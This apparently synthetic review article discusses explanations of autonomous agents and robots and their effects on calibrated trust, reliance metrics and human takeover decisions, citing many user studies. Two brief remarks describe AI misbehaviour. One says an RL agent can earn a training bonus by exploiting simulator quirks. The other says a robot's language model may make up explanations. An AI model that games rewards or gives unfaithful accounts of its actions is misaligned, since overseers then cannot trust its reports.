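# Explaining autonomous agents with people in the loop: effects on trust and task performance

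## What is being explained, and what part do people play?

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal. Examples include a robot that carries blood samples around a hospital and a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to rebook a flight through an airline's systems. People who work with agents have to decide when to rely on them and when to step in, but they usually cannot see the reasons for an agent's actions. An explanation is information that shows a person why an agent acts as it does or what it will do next.

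In human-in-the-loop explanation, people help write explanations, judge them or act on them, so that their response can change the explanation, the agent's plan or the agent itself. Supporters claim that this makes people's trust in an agent match how reliable it is, which researchers call calibrated trust, and that it improves task performance.

### A robot takes a detour

Hospitals already use robots to move specimens and empty beds, the trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026). The article also described a medical assistant in Indiana who used to make 10 to 15 specimen trips a day. In a hypothetical case, a robot is taking a blood sample from a ward to the laboratory. The direct route is down the main corridor, but halfway along, the robot turns off and heads for a service lift on the far side of the building. A nurse who needs the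 result sees the change of route on her phone.

The phone and the detour both have real counterparts in research. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a robot that patrols a rehabilitation unit and sends alerts to the phones of all the staff, with an optional screen for explanations. *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (2026) sets robots 1,350 route problems in which something always lies on the shortest path. Whether the robot should go round it depends on what it is, how urgent the delivery is, what job the robot is doing and whether another route exists. The nurse therefore cannot tell from a map whether a detour shows good judgement or a fault.

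Behind the detour lies a policy, a plan or some mixture. A policy is the rule, often learned, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π: S → A, a mapping from states to actions. In reinforcement learning the agent finds this mapping by trial and error. It acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. The aim is a high return, the sum of later rewards with distant ones marked down:

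Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

When γ is near 0, only the next reward matters much, but as it approaches 1, the later reward for delivering the sample on time counts for almost as much as the reward for a clear stretch of floor now. The policy is now usually a neural network, and people can't inspect it to find a rule for going round hospital beds.

A plan is a sequence of steps set out before the agent acts. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) defines automated planning as computing such sequences from a description of the problem. A plan is easier to read than a network, but Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that a plan conveys the means of reaching a goal and leaves out the reasons for the choices in it. The nurse could read every turn of the route and still not know why it goes by the service lift.

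### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a prediction

Most work on explainable AI has dealt with single predictions. For example, a model receives a scan and returns a diagnosis, and the explanation scores how much each part of the scan contributed. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) contrast a single prediction, y = f(x), with a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where s is the agent's internal state, a is its action and o is what it observes next. Success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory.

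The reason for an action may lie well in the future. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) describe an electricity network planner that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did this to prepare for the evening peak, when the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure. The afternoon's readings alone would not explain the reversal. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) therefore proposes explaining each action by the outcomes expected to follow it, up to a fixed horizon. People seem to give similar explanations unprompted. In the 240 human explanations of an agent's behaviour behind *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), participants often referred to later actions that the current one made possible.

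Early errors also compound. If the delivery robot starts with the wrong floor in its memory, it can make every later turn correctly for that floor and still take the sample to the wrong place. Chaduvula and colleagues looked for this in LLM agents working on airline-service and web tasks. A separate LLM read the log of each run, without knowing the outcome, and marked the kinds of mistake in it. Faulty state tracking, where the agent loses track of what is true or already done, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs, and runs that contained it had a 49% lower probability of success. These are correlations based on a model's labels, but they are consistent with small errors compounding. Feature-scoring methods could show which kinds of behaviour went with success overall, but could not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular run.

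In practice, the timing of an explanation may matter most. A person can intervene while a robot is making a delivery, whereas a prediction arrives complete. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022), a survey of trust in agents, distinguishes information that reaches the supervisor before the agent acts, while it presents its choice, and afterwards. If the robot explains itself in the second minute of its trip, the nurse can still redirect it. An hour later, the same explanation is useful mainly to whoever maintains the robot.

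### What people ask

When the nurse asks "What is it doing?", she wants facts, such as that the robot is taking the service lift to the laboratory. When she asks "Why this?", she wants a reason, perhaps that porters are moving a patient's bed along the main corridor. She asks "Why not that?" when she has an alternative in mind, such as waiting for the bed to pass, and a decent answer has to compare the two options. She asks "What next?" to find out whether the robot will rejoin the corridor and when the sample will arrive. The answers all contribute to her mental model, which is her picture of how the robot works and what it will do.

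A "why" question often leaves unstated the alternative the asker has in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded that people ask why one thing happened *rather than* another. This is a contrastive question, and the alternative that didn't happen is its foil. Krarup and colleagues give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. The nurse's "why the service lift?" is ambiguous in the same way, since her foil could be waiting, the main lift or a human porter. Miller adds that people expect one or two selected causes instead of the full set, and that explaining works like a conversation,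 fitted to what the listener already believes. An explanation that ignores the foil tends to become the kind of answer Fox and colleagues feared, "because it got me closer to the goal".

The two best counts of how often people ask contrastive questions seem to contradict each other. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why" and 89.9% were contrastive. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched clips of household robots or read lists of the robots' chores. Why-questions made up 9.8% of these, and only 28% of those spelled out a contrast. Questions about the details of what the robot had done were the largest group, at 21.4%.

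Part of the gap arises because the studies counted contrasts differently. The largest group in the planning study, 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan, and the researchers supplied "rather than not being used" as the foil, whereas Wachowiak and colleagues counted only the contrasts that people stated. The planning study also concerned people who already knew the problem well, while most people in the robot study had little experience with robots, and the novices asked more about simple facts. A nurse who knows the building will probably ask "why not the corridor?", while a visitor will probably ask what the robot is doing. Participants in the robot study rated the importance of why-questions at 3.58 on a five-point scale, the second-lowest score of twelve categories, and rated questions about how the robot would handle problems at 4.01.

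### Producing, judging and acting

People can produce explanations, judge them or act on them. A porter produces one by writing down why robots should keep clear of bed transfers, and engineers train the robot on the note. A ward manager judges explanations by reading two accounts of the same detour and marking the one that fits what happened. The nurse acts on an explanation when she reads that the robot is avoiding a bed, sees that the bed has gone, and changes the route, corrects the robot's map or fetches the sample herself.

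When a message reads "Route changed: obstacle ahead" and accepts no reply, the nurse has no way to say that the obstacle left a minute ago, even if she knows it did. In *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium*, Ferguson, Batra and colleagues describe a project for the US defence research agency DARPA that began with one-way explanations, such as heat maps and lists of features. They found that these had mostly positive but limited effects, and report that explanations became considerably more useful once people could explore or edit them.

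One of their experiments resembles the delivery robot case. An agent had to follow written directions through a photo-realistic building. It displayed its five best candidate routes, and a person chose one. The score for how closely the route followed the directions was 60.2% when the agent chose alone and 69.0% when a person chose. A perfect chooser would have reached 84.6%. The person's choice helped, but we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the way the agent displayed its routes.

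### From expert systems to LLM agents

Explanation in AI began with expert systems, programs that applied rules to give advice such as a diagnosis. Users wanted to know how and why the program had reached its answer before they would accept it, and the explanation was a trace of the rules. Later, designers of virtual training made simulated colleagues and opponents explain their behavior in terms of goals and intentions. In the early 2010s, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues applied the idea to teams of people and agents in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*. They argued that explanations should help people fit their own work around what the agent intends. Seeing the agent's reasons should also make people trust it more, and so be readier to act on what it tells them.

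Harbers and colleagues tested this with a computer game in which a person and an agent fetch coloured blocks from rooms in a set order, as fast as possible, without seeing each other. Each of 16 people played twice. In both games the agent reported what it saw and did. In one game it also explained its purpose, for example by adding "to search for an orange block" to "I am going to Room B3". Teams took 596 seconds on average with explanations and 593 without. With explanations, people said they had a better idea of what the agent was doing (6.1 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale), but their rating of how well they understood its *reasons* hardly changed. The sample was small, and the researchers suspected that the task was too simple, because a player could usually guess the agent's purpose from its actions. They did not measure trust, so they left that half of their argument untested.

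In 2017, when DARPA's programme on explainable AI was new and concentrated on machine learning, Fox and colleagues argued for explaining planners as well. Tool-using LLM agents are now the dominant kind, according to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), and they keep internal state and adapt over long runs. Some share a plan for the user to edit before they start. Users mostly see a trace, the record of the agent's steps, often with the agent's own comments. LLMs can easily write fluent comments, but a readable explanation is not necessarily faithful, meaning that it may not match what actually produced the behaviour. Wachowiak and colleagues warn, for example, that a robot's language model may make up its answers if it has no access to the robot's logs.

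### Why trust and performance can part ways

Calibrated trust does not always improve people's work. A nurse who knows when the robot is likely to be wrong can overrule it then and otherwise leave it alone, but this helps only if she can do better herself. She may know on which floor the robot is likely to go wrong and not know the way around that floor either. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, with help from an AI. Seeing the AI's confidence in each prediction made their trust better calibrated, since they followed it more when its confidence was highest, but their final accuracy did not improve. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so rejecting its low-confidence answers gained them nothing. In a follow-up with nine people, a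 chart of the reasons behind each prediction did not calibrate trust.

Accuracy can also improve without better calibration. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Explanations made people accept the AI's answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. This is the opposite of calibration, but people's accuracy still rose because almost anything that makes them agree more often with such an accurate AI improves their results.

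People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their confidence rose modestly over the three stages, but their accuracy was 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation.

All three experiments concern single predictions. With a moving agent, the two outcomes can diverge more easily, because the nurse may recognise a bad detour only when it is too late to redirect the robot. Reading explanations also takes time, and Harbers and colleagues thought this might have cancelled out any time their explanations saved.

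## How can we tell whether trust is calibrated?

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, is the usual starting point. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See worried about accidents caused by trusting machines too much. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also worried about people trusting machines too little. In paper mills, for example, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit.

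### What appropriate trust means

Calibration is only one part of appropriate trust in Lee and See's account. A nurse who expects the delivery robot to arrive on time nine times in ten has calibrated trust if it does, but overtrusts it if it arrives on time only six times in ten.

A nurse's trust in robots can be right on average but wrong for particular robots or situations. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely trust follows differences in capability. A nurse who trusts every robot in the hospital about equally, when some are far more reliable than others, has poor resolution. "Specificity" is their term for how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A nurse whose trust has high specificity might trust a robot in the lifts but not at heavy doors, and trust it less at visiting time, when the corridors fill up.

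Resolution and specificity matter for explanations because people decide about one action at a time. Cancro and colleagues point out that a supervisor who knows an agent was right in 99% of tests still can't tell whether the current case is the one in a hundred that the agent gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all.

Lee and See also sort the information behind trust into performance (what the agent has achieved), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Most explanations of behaviour give process information, so the nurse has to infer from the robot's reasons how well it will perform, and she can get that wrong.

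### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that can influence reliance, which is a behaviour. Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A nurse who trusts the robot may still carry the sample herself because loading it takes longer than the walk. Another might distrust the robot but use it anyway because she has six patients waiting. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time all affect what people do, so Lee and See warn against treating behaviour as trust.

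People's stated trust in a system partly predicts how often they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting and relying on an AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. A general disposition to trust may predict even less. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught more of its failures in one condition than the others did (53.4% against 18.7%).

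### Two error rates and one score

People can rely on an agent wrongly in two ways, and each has its own rate:

over-reliance rate = P(person accepts | agent is wrong)

under-reliance rate = P(person rejects | agent is right)

Reliance is appropriate when the person accepts the agent's right actions and rejects its wrong ones, so the rates of accepting wrong actions and rejecting right ones are both low. The matching rates for trust use whether she says she trusts an action instead of whether she accepts it.

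Some researchers measure calibration with a single agreement score, the share of cases in which a person trusts correct work or distrusts faulty work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with an LLM agent that booked flights and paid credit-card bills, scored trust this way. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted a plan to give a correct outcome. An answer scored 1 if the person trusted a plan that experts had given the top mark, or distrusted a plan with any lower mark, and 0 otherwise.

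Suppose the delivery robot proposes 100 plans, of which 70 are good and 30 are bad. Before the robot explains anything, the nurse trusts 56 of the good plans and 6 of the bad ones. She is right to trust the 56 good plans and to distrust the other 24 bad ones, so her agreement score is 80%. After the robot gives reasons that she finds convincing, she trusts 68 good plans and 24 bad ones, and is right about 68 + 6 = 74. She now trusts 92 plans instead of 62, but her trust is less well calibrated because her agreement score has fallen to 74%.

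If she trusted every plan without reading it, she would score 70%, only four points lower. The two rates show how close she has come to doing that, which the score alone does not show.

| | Good plans trusted | Bad plans trusted | Agreement if 70 of 100 plans are good | Agreement if 95 of 100 plans are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| After the explanation | 97% | 80% | 74% | 93% |
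| Trusting everything | 100% | 100% | 70% | 95% |

In the last column, the nurse has the same habits but a better robot. She still trusts 80% of bad plans after the explanation, but bad plans are now rare, so the explanation that lowered her score before now appears to raise it by 13 points. With these habits, the explanation raises her score only when more than about 78% of the plans are good. Agreement scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the agents were right equally often.

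*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and on the specifications, with an explanation for each. People with the fuller display accepted more of the correct advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). The fall in rejections was not statistically clear across the study's four conditions, but there was no evidence that the fuller display helped people tell good advice from bad.

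Even so, "appropriate reliance" rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because Mishra and colleagues defined it as the share of final decisions that were correct. Always following the AI would have scored 75%. People did slightly better than chance at choosing when to override the AI, since 68% of their overrides rejected correct advice, compared with 75% if they had overridden it at random.

### Questionnaires, interventions and advice

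A questionnaire is the easiest way to measure trust, but researchers can tell whether a rating of 4 out of 5 is right only by comparing it with the agent's record. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes much of the field for still measuring trust as one overall rating. Asking about each plan separately, as in *Plan-Then-Execute*, solves this problem because researchers can judge each answer right or wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) separately measures whether people spot an error in an AI's reasoning, whether they agree with its verdict, and whether they say they trust it. It treats trust as miscalibrated when people miss an error and rely heavily on the AI.

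With an agent that acts, researchers can also record when people take control. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* who took part in execution could approve the agent's next action, send written feedback and have it try again, or specify the action themselves. These choices are closer to what the nurse does at work. Lee and See's objection still applies, since she might approve an action because she is busy. If she does nothing, she may have judged the route to be good or not looked at it.

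The most developed measures of calibrated trust come from studies of AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. In 20 of them, people answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The first answer helps researchers distinguish people who followed the advice from those who had already reached the same conclusion.

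Ten of the studies used a pair of measures that take into account a person's answer before seeing the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer against wrong advice. Another ten studies looked only at the advice and the final answer. This older method counts a person who was wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong as over-relying on the AI. The newer measures leave this case out because the advice changed nothing. Papers can therefore report different amounts of "over-reliance" for the same behaviour. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance under that name and only eight reported under-reliance, so at least five reported over-reliance but not under-reliance.

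Reporting both how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep their own correct answers can change the conclusion. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only feature-based explanations (interval 0.3–32.9%). They also kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation (interval 1.0–24.6%). Both estimates were imprecise, but the first result alone would have favored using examples.

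This design is harder to use with agents. The nurse would have to plan her own route before seeing the robot's, which takes time and might make her a better judge of routes than she would normally be.

### Relying too much, or at the wrong times

Accepting wrong advice does not prove that a person relies on an AI too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out a contradiction in earlier experiments. People using an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little, but most of their losses came from accepting its mistakes, which suggests that they followed it too much.

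Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from whether she chooses the right occasions. They define the reliance level as

γ = P(person follows the AI | person and AI disagree)

They then compare the person's score, B, with two ideal scores. R is the score of someone who makes the best possible use of the same information. Rᵐ is the score of someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but who picks the best occasions for it. This splits the shortfall in two:

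reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Here Δ is how far R exceeds the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.

Suppose the nurse and the robot disagree about 100 routes. The robot is right about 60 and the nurse about the other 40, and her screen shows enough to tell which is which, so R is 100. She follows the robot 70 times, 50 when it is right and 20 when it is wrong. She also keeps her own route on 20 of the 40 occasions when she is right, so she makes 50 + 20 = 70 correct decisions. With the same 70 follows, she could have made 90 correct decisions by following the robot on all 60 routes where it was right and only 10 where it was wrong. Of her 30 errors, then, 10 come from following too often and 20 from following at the wrong times. Always following the robot would score 60, so Δ is 100 − 60 = 40, and the two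 losses are 10/40 = 25% and 20/40 = 50%. Under the usual count, 20 of her 30 errors would be classed as over-reliance.

The distinction changes how we should read a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this barely lowered their scores. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people to be more sceptical in general would hardly have helped, because they needed help spotting the AI's wrong answers. Guo and colleagues estimated the ideal scores from the experiment's own data, which overstates them, but a more cautious estimate led to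 the same conclusions.

The method also shows when an experiment leaves little room to improve on the AI by adding human judgment. In Lai and Tan's deception task, the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from using both judgments instead of the AI's alone.

All these measures depend on knowing the right answer. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hypothetical hiker whose AI tool correctly recommends the shorter of two paths. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under when a storm breaks, slips and injures their head. Because the advice was right and the hiker followed it, this would count as a success on a reliance score. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes sense where the goals, options and outcomes are settled, and that researchers often treat messier decisions as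 if they were settled too. They make the same objection to Guo and colleagues' framework.

I think this limits the measures without making them useless. Some outcomes are clear, such as whether a blood sample reaches the laboratory on time, but others depend on who grades them. *Plan-Then-Execute* counted a plan that covered every requirement but got one detail wrong as faulty, the same as a plan that missed the task altogether. A participant who trusted the nearly correct plan, perhaps expecting to fix the detail later, counted as miscalibrated.

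### What a correlation with trust can show

The largest body of evidence on explanation and trust mostly lacks a measure of how much trust was warranted. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. They call this moderate in the abstract and weak in the results section. "Weak" seems fairer, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

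The correlation also varies widely between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation reflects real differences rather than chance (I² = 78%). Their estimate of the variance of the true correlations (τ² = 0.009) implies that most lie between zero and 0.4. The meta-analysis is decent evidence that explanations and trust tend to go together, and that the link is usually small. It cannot show that explanations cause the trust in any particular setting, or that the systems deserved it. Sixty of the studies used questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. The analysis does not measure whether people trusted the system when it was right.

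In the example of the robot's 100 plans, the explanation that led the nurse to trust 24 bad plans raised the number she trusted from 62 to 92, a correlation of 0.36 between explanation and trust. A perfect explanation would have led her to trust the 70 good plans and none of the bad ones, raising the number only from 62 to 70, a correlation of 0.08. The harmful explanation therefore has more than four times the correlation of the perfect one. If most of the robot's plans had been bad, a perfect explanation could have lowered her trust.

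Some studies that claim to test calibration measure only trust. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained agents to play video games and fitted simpler models, such as decision trees, to copy their choices. In their "Trust Calibration Task", people watch paired clips of the original agent and the simpler copy, and rate their trust in each one's decisions from 1 to 5. In the experiment itself, 50 people used a decision tree to work out its move in four situations from *Ms. Pac-Man*, then rated their overall trust in the tree. A 5 meant that they would fully rely on its decisions. Qian and Zhao (2026) included the same task in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, which describes an earlier version of the method, and they concluded that the method "enhances user trust".

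Neither study compared the ratings with the quality of the moves, so a rating of 5 counts in the method's favour even if the tree is about to steer Ms. Pac-Man into a ghost. To test calibration, the researchers would need to show viewers clips of both good and bad moves, stop each clip before the outcome, and ask whether they would let the agent carry on. They would then need to report the answers separately for good and bad moves, with and without the tree.

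## Can samples and summaries of behaviour show people when to trust a learned agent?

The delivery robot's policy is probably a neural network, so the nurse can't read it as a set of rules. She also can't check the robot's choice in every situation, because there are too many. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) simulated a recycling robot that picks items off a short conveyor belt, and even this simple task has about 80,000 possible states.

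Someone who watches a robot for an hour will mostly see it rolling down empty corridors, where good and bad policies look alike. Researchers have therefore tried to pick out a few moments that reveal more. People see these before they start work, so they can decide where to watch the robot closely.

### Choosing which moments to show

Most of these methods use action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

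Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical when the choice of action there matters greatly. One of their two definitions compares the best action with the average one:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − meanₐ Q(s, a) > t

A state passes the threshold t if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well. The other definition uses the probabilities with which the policy picks its actions:

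H(π(·|s)) < t

H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across the actions. An agent that picks each of four actions a quarter of the time has an entropy of 1.39. If it picks one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, the entropy is 0.17. Low entropy marks a critical state only if the agent acts randomly when its choice of action doesn't matter, so Huang and colleagues trained their agents with a bonus for randomness. They still found action values more reliable, because an agent can sometimes earn the bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

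In the same year Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, published an algorithm that makes short video summaries of an agent. It measures a state's importance by the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Some later versions use the gap between the best and second-best actions. The choice of measure matters, as these invented action values for the delivery robot show:

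| State | Forward | Left | Right | Wait | Best minus mean | Best minus worst | Best minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bed rolling out of a doorway | −10 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 6 |
| Open stairwell on the right | 8 | 8 | −12 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

All three measures rank the bed above the empty corridor. The HIGHLIGHTS measure puts the stairwell first because one action there is disastrous, even though the other three are equally good and almost any trained robot would avoid the stairs. Amir and Amir acknowledge that this is a weakness when an agent has many possible actions, since the worst may be one it would never choose.

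HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the agent plays 50 simulated games. It calculates the importance of each new state and adds clips until the summary holds five. After that, a new clip replaces the least important one only if its state is more important. Each clip runs for 40 steps, including ten after the important state, and the algorithm then skips 50 states so that clips don't overlap. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important, so that the summary doesn't show five nearly identical escapes.

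### Two driving policies

Huang and colleagues wanted people to use critical states to decide whether to use an agent and when to take over from it. A person might refuse to use the agent if she sees it do something wrong or treat an unimportant state as critical. If she does use it, she can leave it alone in the dangerous situations she has seen it handle, and take over in those that were not among the critical states she was shown.

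They first tested this on Pong, a game in which a paddle has to hit a ball past an opponent. Five groups saw hand-made sets of critical states, and a sixth was told only that the policy won 95% of the time. The groups were small, with 72 people in all. People who saw the paddle make a wrong move trusted the policy much less than those who saw a faultless set (p < 0.0001). But leaving out a critical state did not lower trust, although the omission should have warned people that the paddle would probably miss balls coming from above. Sets with a missing or superfluous state made people slightly more willing to take control, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). This is a problem for the method because the nurse most needs warning about dangers the robot has not learned to recognise, and these appear only as gaps in what she sees.

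The main experiment used two neural networks that steered a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. Policy A had 10,000 rounds of training and crashed once every 700 steps on average. Policy B had 3,000 rounds and crashed once every 640 steps, about 9% more often, and it failed in some simple situations that A could handle. Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 steps, took the most critical tenth of the states, grouped them by similarity into ten clusters and kept the most critical state from each.

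Sixty people saw both policies. One group saw the ten critical states, another saw randomly chosen states, and a third watched a one-minute rollout, an uninterrupted recording of the car driving. Everyone then rated the policies and said, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to take control in each of nine traffic scenes, seven of them critical.

People who had seen critical states tended to prefer policy A to policy B on all five questions, while those who had seen random states rated the two about equally. But there was only weak evidence that the effect of policy quality on trust depended on which states people had seen (p = 0.1), and the follow-up comparisons between A and B were not statistically significant. The critical-states group did agree significantly more with A's choice of critical states than with B's (p = 0.01).

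The answers about taking control were clearer. The difference between the two policies depended on what people had seen (p = 0.005), and only the critical-states group was significantly more willing to take over from B than from A (p = 0.001). That group was also less willing than the others to take over from either policy. Seeing critical states therefore seems to have raised trust overall and helped people tell the policies apart.

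This is better evidence of calibration than a trust rating alone, because one policy really was worse. But it doesn't show that people knew *when* to take over. The analysis pooled all seven critical scenes, so people could have produced this result by being warier of B in every scene, including those it handled well. They also only said what they would do, and nobody measured whether their interventions would have prevented crashes.

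### What summaries of highlights add

Amir and Amir tested whether summaries help people choose between agents. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents, one for 200 games, one for 400 and one for 2,000. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and picked one to play for them, with a bonus for picking the better agent. People chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play (odds ratio 12.1) or random clips (odds ratio 2.4). Clips from the start were misleading when people compared the best and worst agents, perhaps because the best one took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped more than the basic version on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents.

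People's confidence did not reliably rise with their accuracy. In the first experiment, they chose correctly between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they felt no surer of their choices. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary don't realise how much it leaves out.

Separate summaries of two fairly good agents can show both taking the same sensible actions at the same important moments. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) therefore builds summaries from the agents' disagreements. Its algorithm runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would do. When their choices differ, it lets the second agent act for a few steps from that point and compares the states the two agents reach. The summary shows the disagreements that led to the largest differences in value, with both agents on screen together.

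In a test with 74 people, the agents played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. In all three pairings of agents, people who saw where the agents disagreed picked the better one significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, although they were no more confident or satisfied. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies a closely related task, judging whether a policy has improved after feedback.

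Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, chose summaries specifically to help people decide when to take over. Their method trains a simple model on the clips in a candidate summary and then measures how well that model predicts the agent's actions elsewhere:

score = average of log P(agent's action | state), over states not in the summary

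A summary scores well if someone who copied the behaviour in it would act like the agent in new situations. The test agent drove well in three lanes of a highway, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. After watching five episodes, 160 people saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take control. Those who saw a high-scoring summary chose correctly more often than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

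This experiment examined particular moments, which Huang and colleagues' pooled analysis did not. But it had no group without a summary, so the results could mean that a good summary helps or that a bad one does harm. Because people had to take over in exactly one scene of each pair, the experiment also can't show whether they would intervene too often on a real drive.

### Do striking moments mislead people about ordinary ones?

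The main objection to such summaries is that the striking moments they show are unusual. A nurse who has seen only a robot's five narrowest escapes may badly misjudge how it handles a routine delivery. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that measures of importance tend to pick out extreme behaviour, where the agent risks doing much worse than it would by taking its best action.

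People can misjudge an agent by giving too much weight to one event in a summary. In Amitai and Amir's experiment, the best Frogger agent scored about twice as much as its rivals, but many people who watched its HIGHLIGHTS summary thought it was indecisive, apparently because of a single clip in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs. In a pilot by Menkes and colleagues, people who had seen a summary with a collision tended to match it to other scenes with collisions, regardless of the agent's speed or lane changes.

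Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested the objection most directly. They made eleven kinds of summary for three Frogger agents of different ability, and 77 people judged how far each agent would get and how much help it needed. The researchers compared the pattern of these judgements across the three agents with the agents' real records, using a divergence score from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

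People who saw clips of common situations accurately judged how far the agents would get relative to one another (a divergence of 0.00) but poorly judged how much help each needed (0.73). Clips of rare situations had the opposite effect (0.92 and 0.03). Summaries containing both kinds of clip had a divergence of 0.06 on each question. Summaries of only the least promising moments did badly on both (0.51 and 0.53), partly because they made all the agents look equally weak.

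These figures describe the pattern of average answers and come without significance tests, so small differences between them mean little. But the contrast between common and rare situations is large and supports the objection. It also suggests a fairly easy remedy: show people some ordinary moments too. But a summary with one clip of every kind left people least confident and gave them a poor picture of the agents, perhaps because half its clips showed rare situations or an agent with no clear preference between actions.

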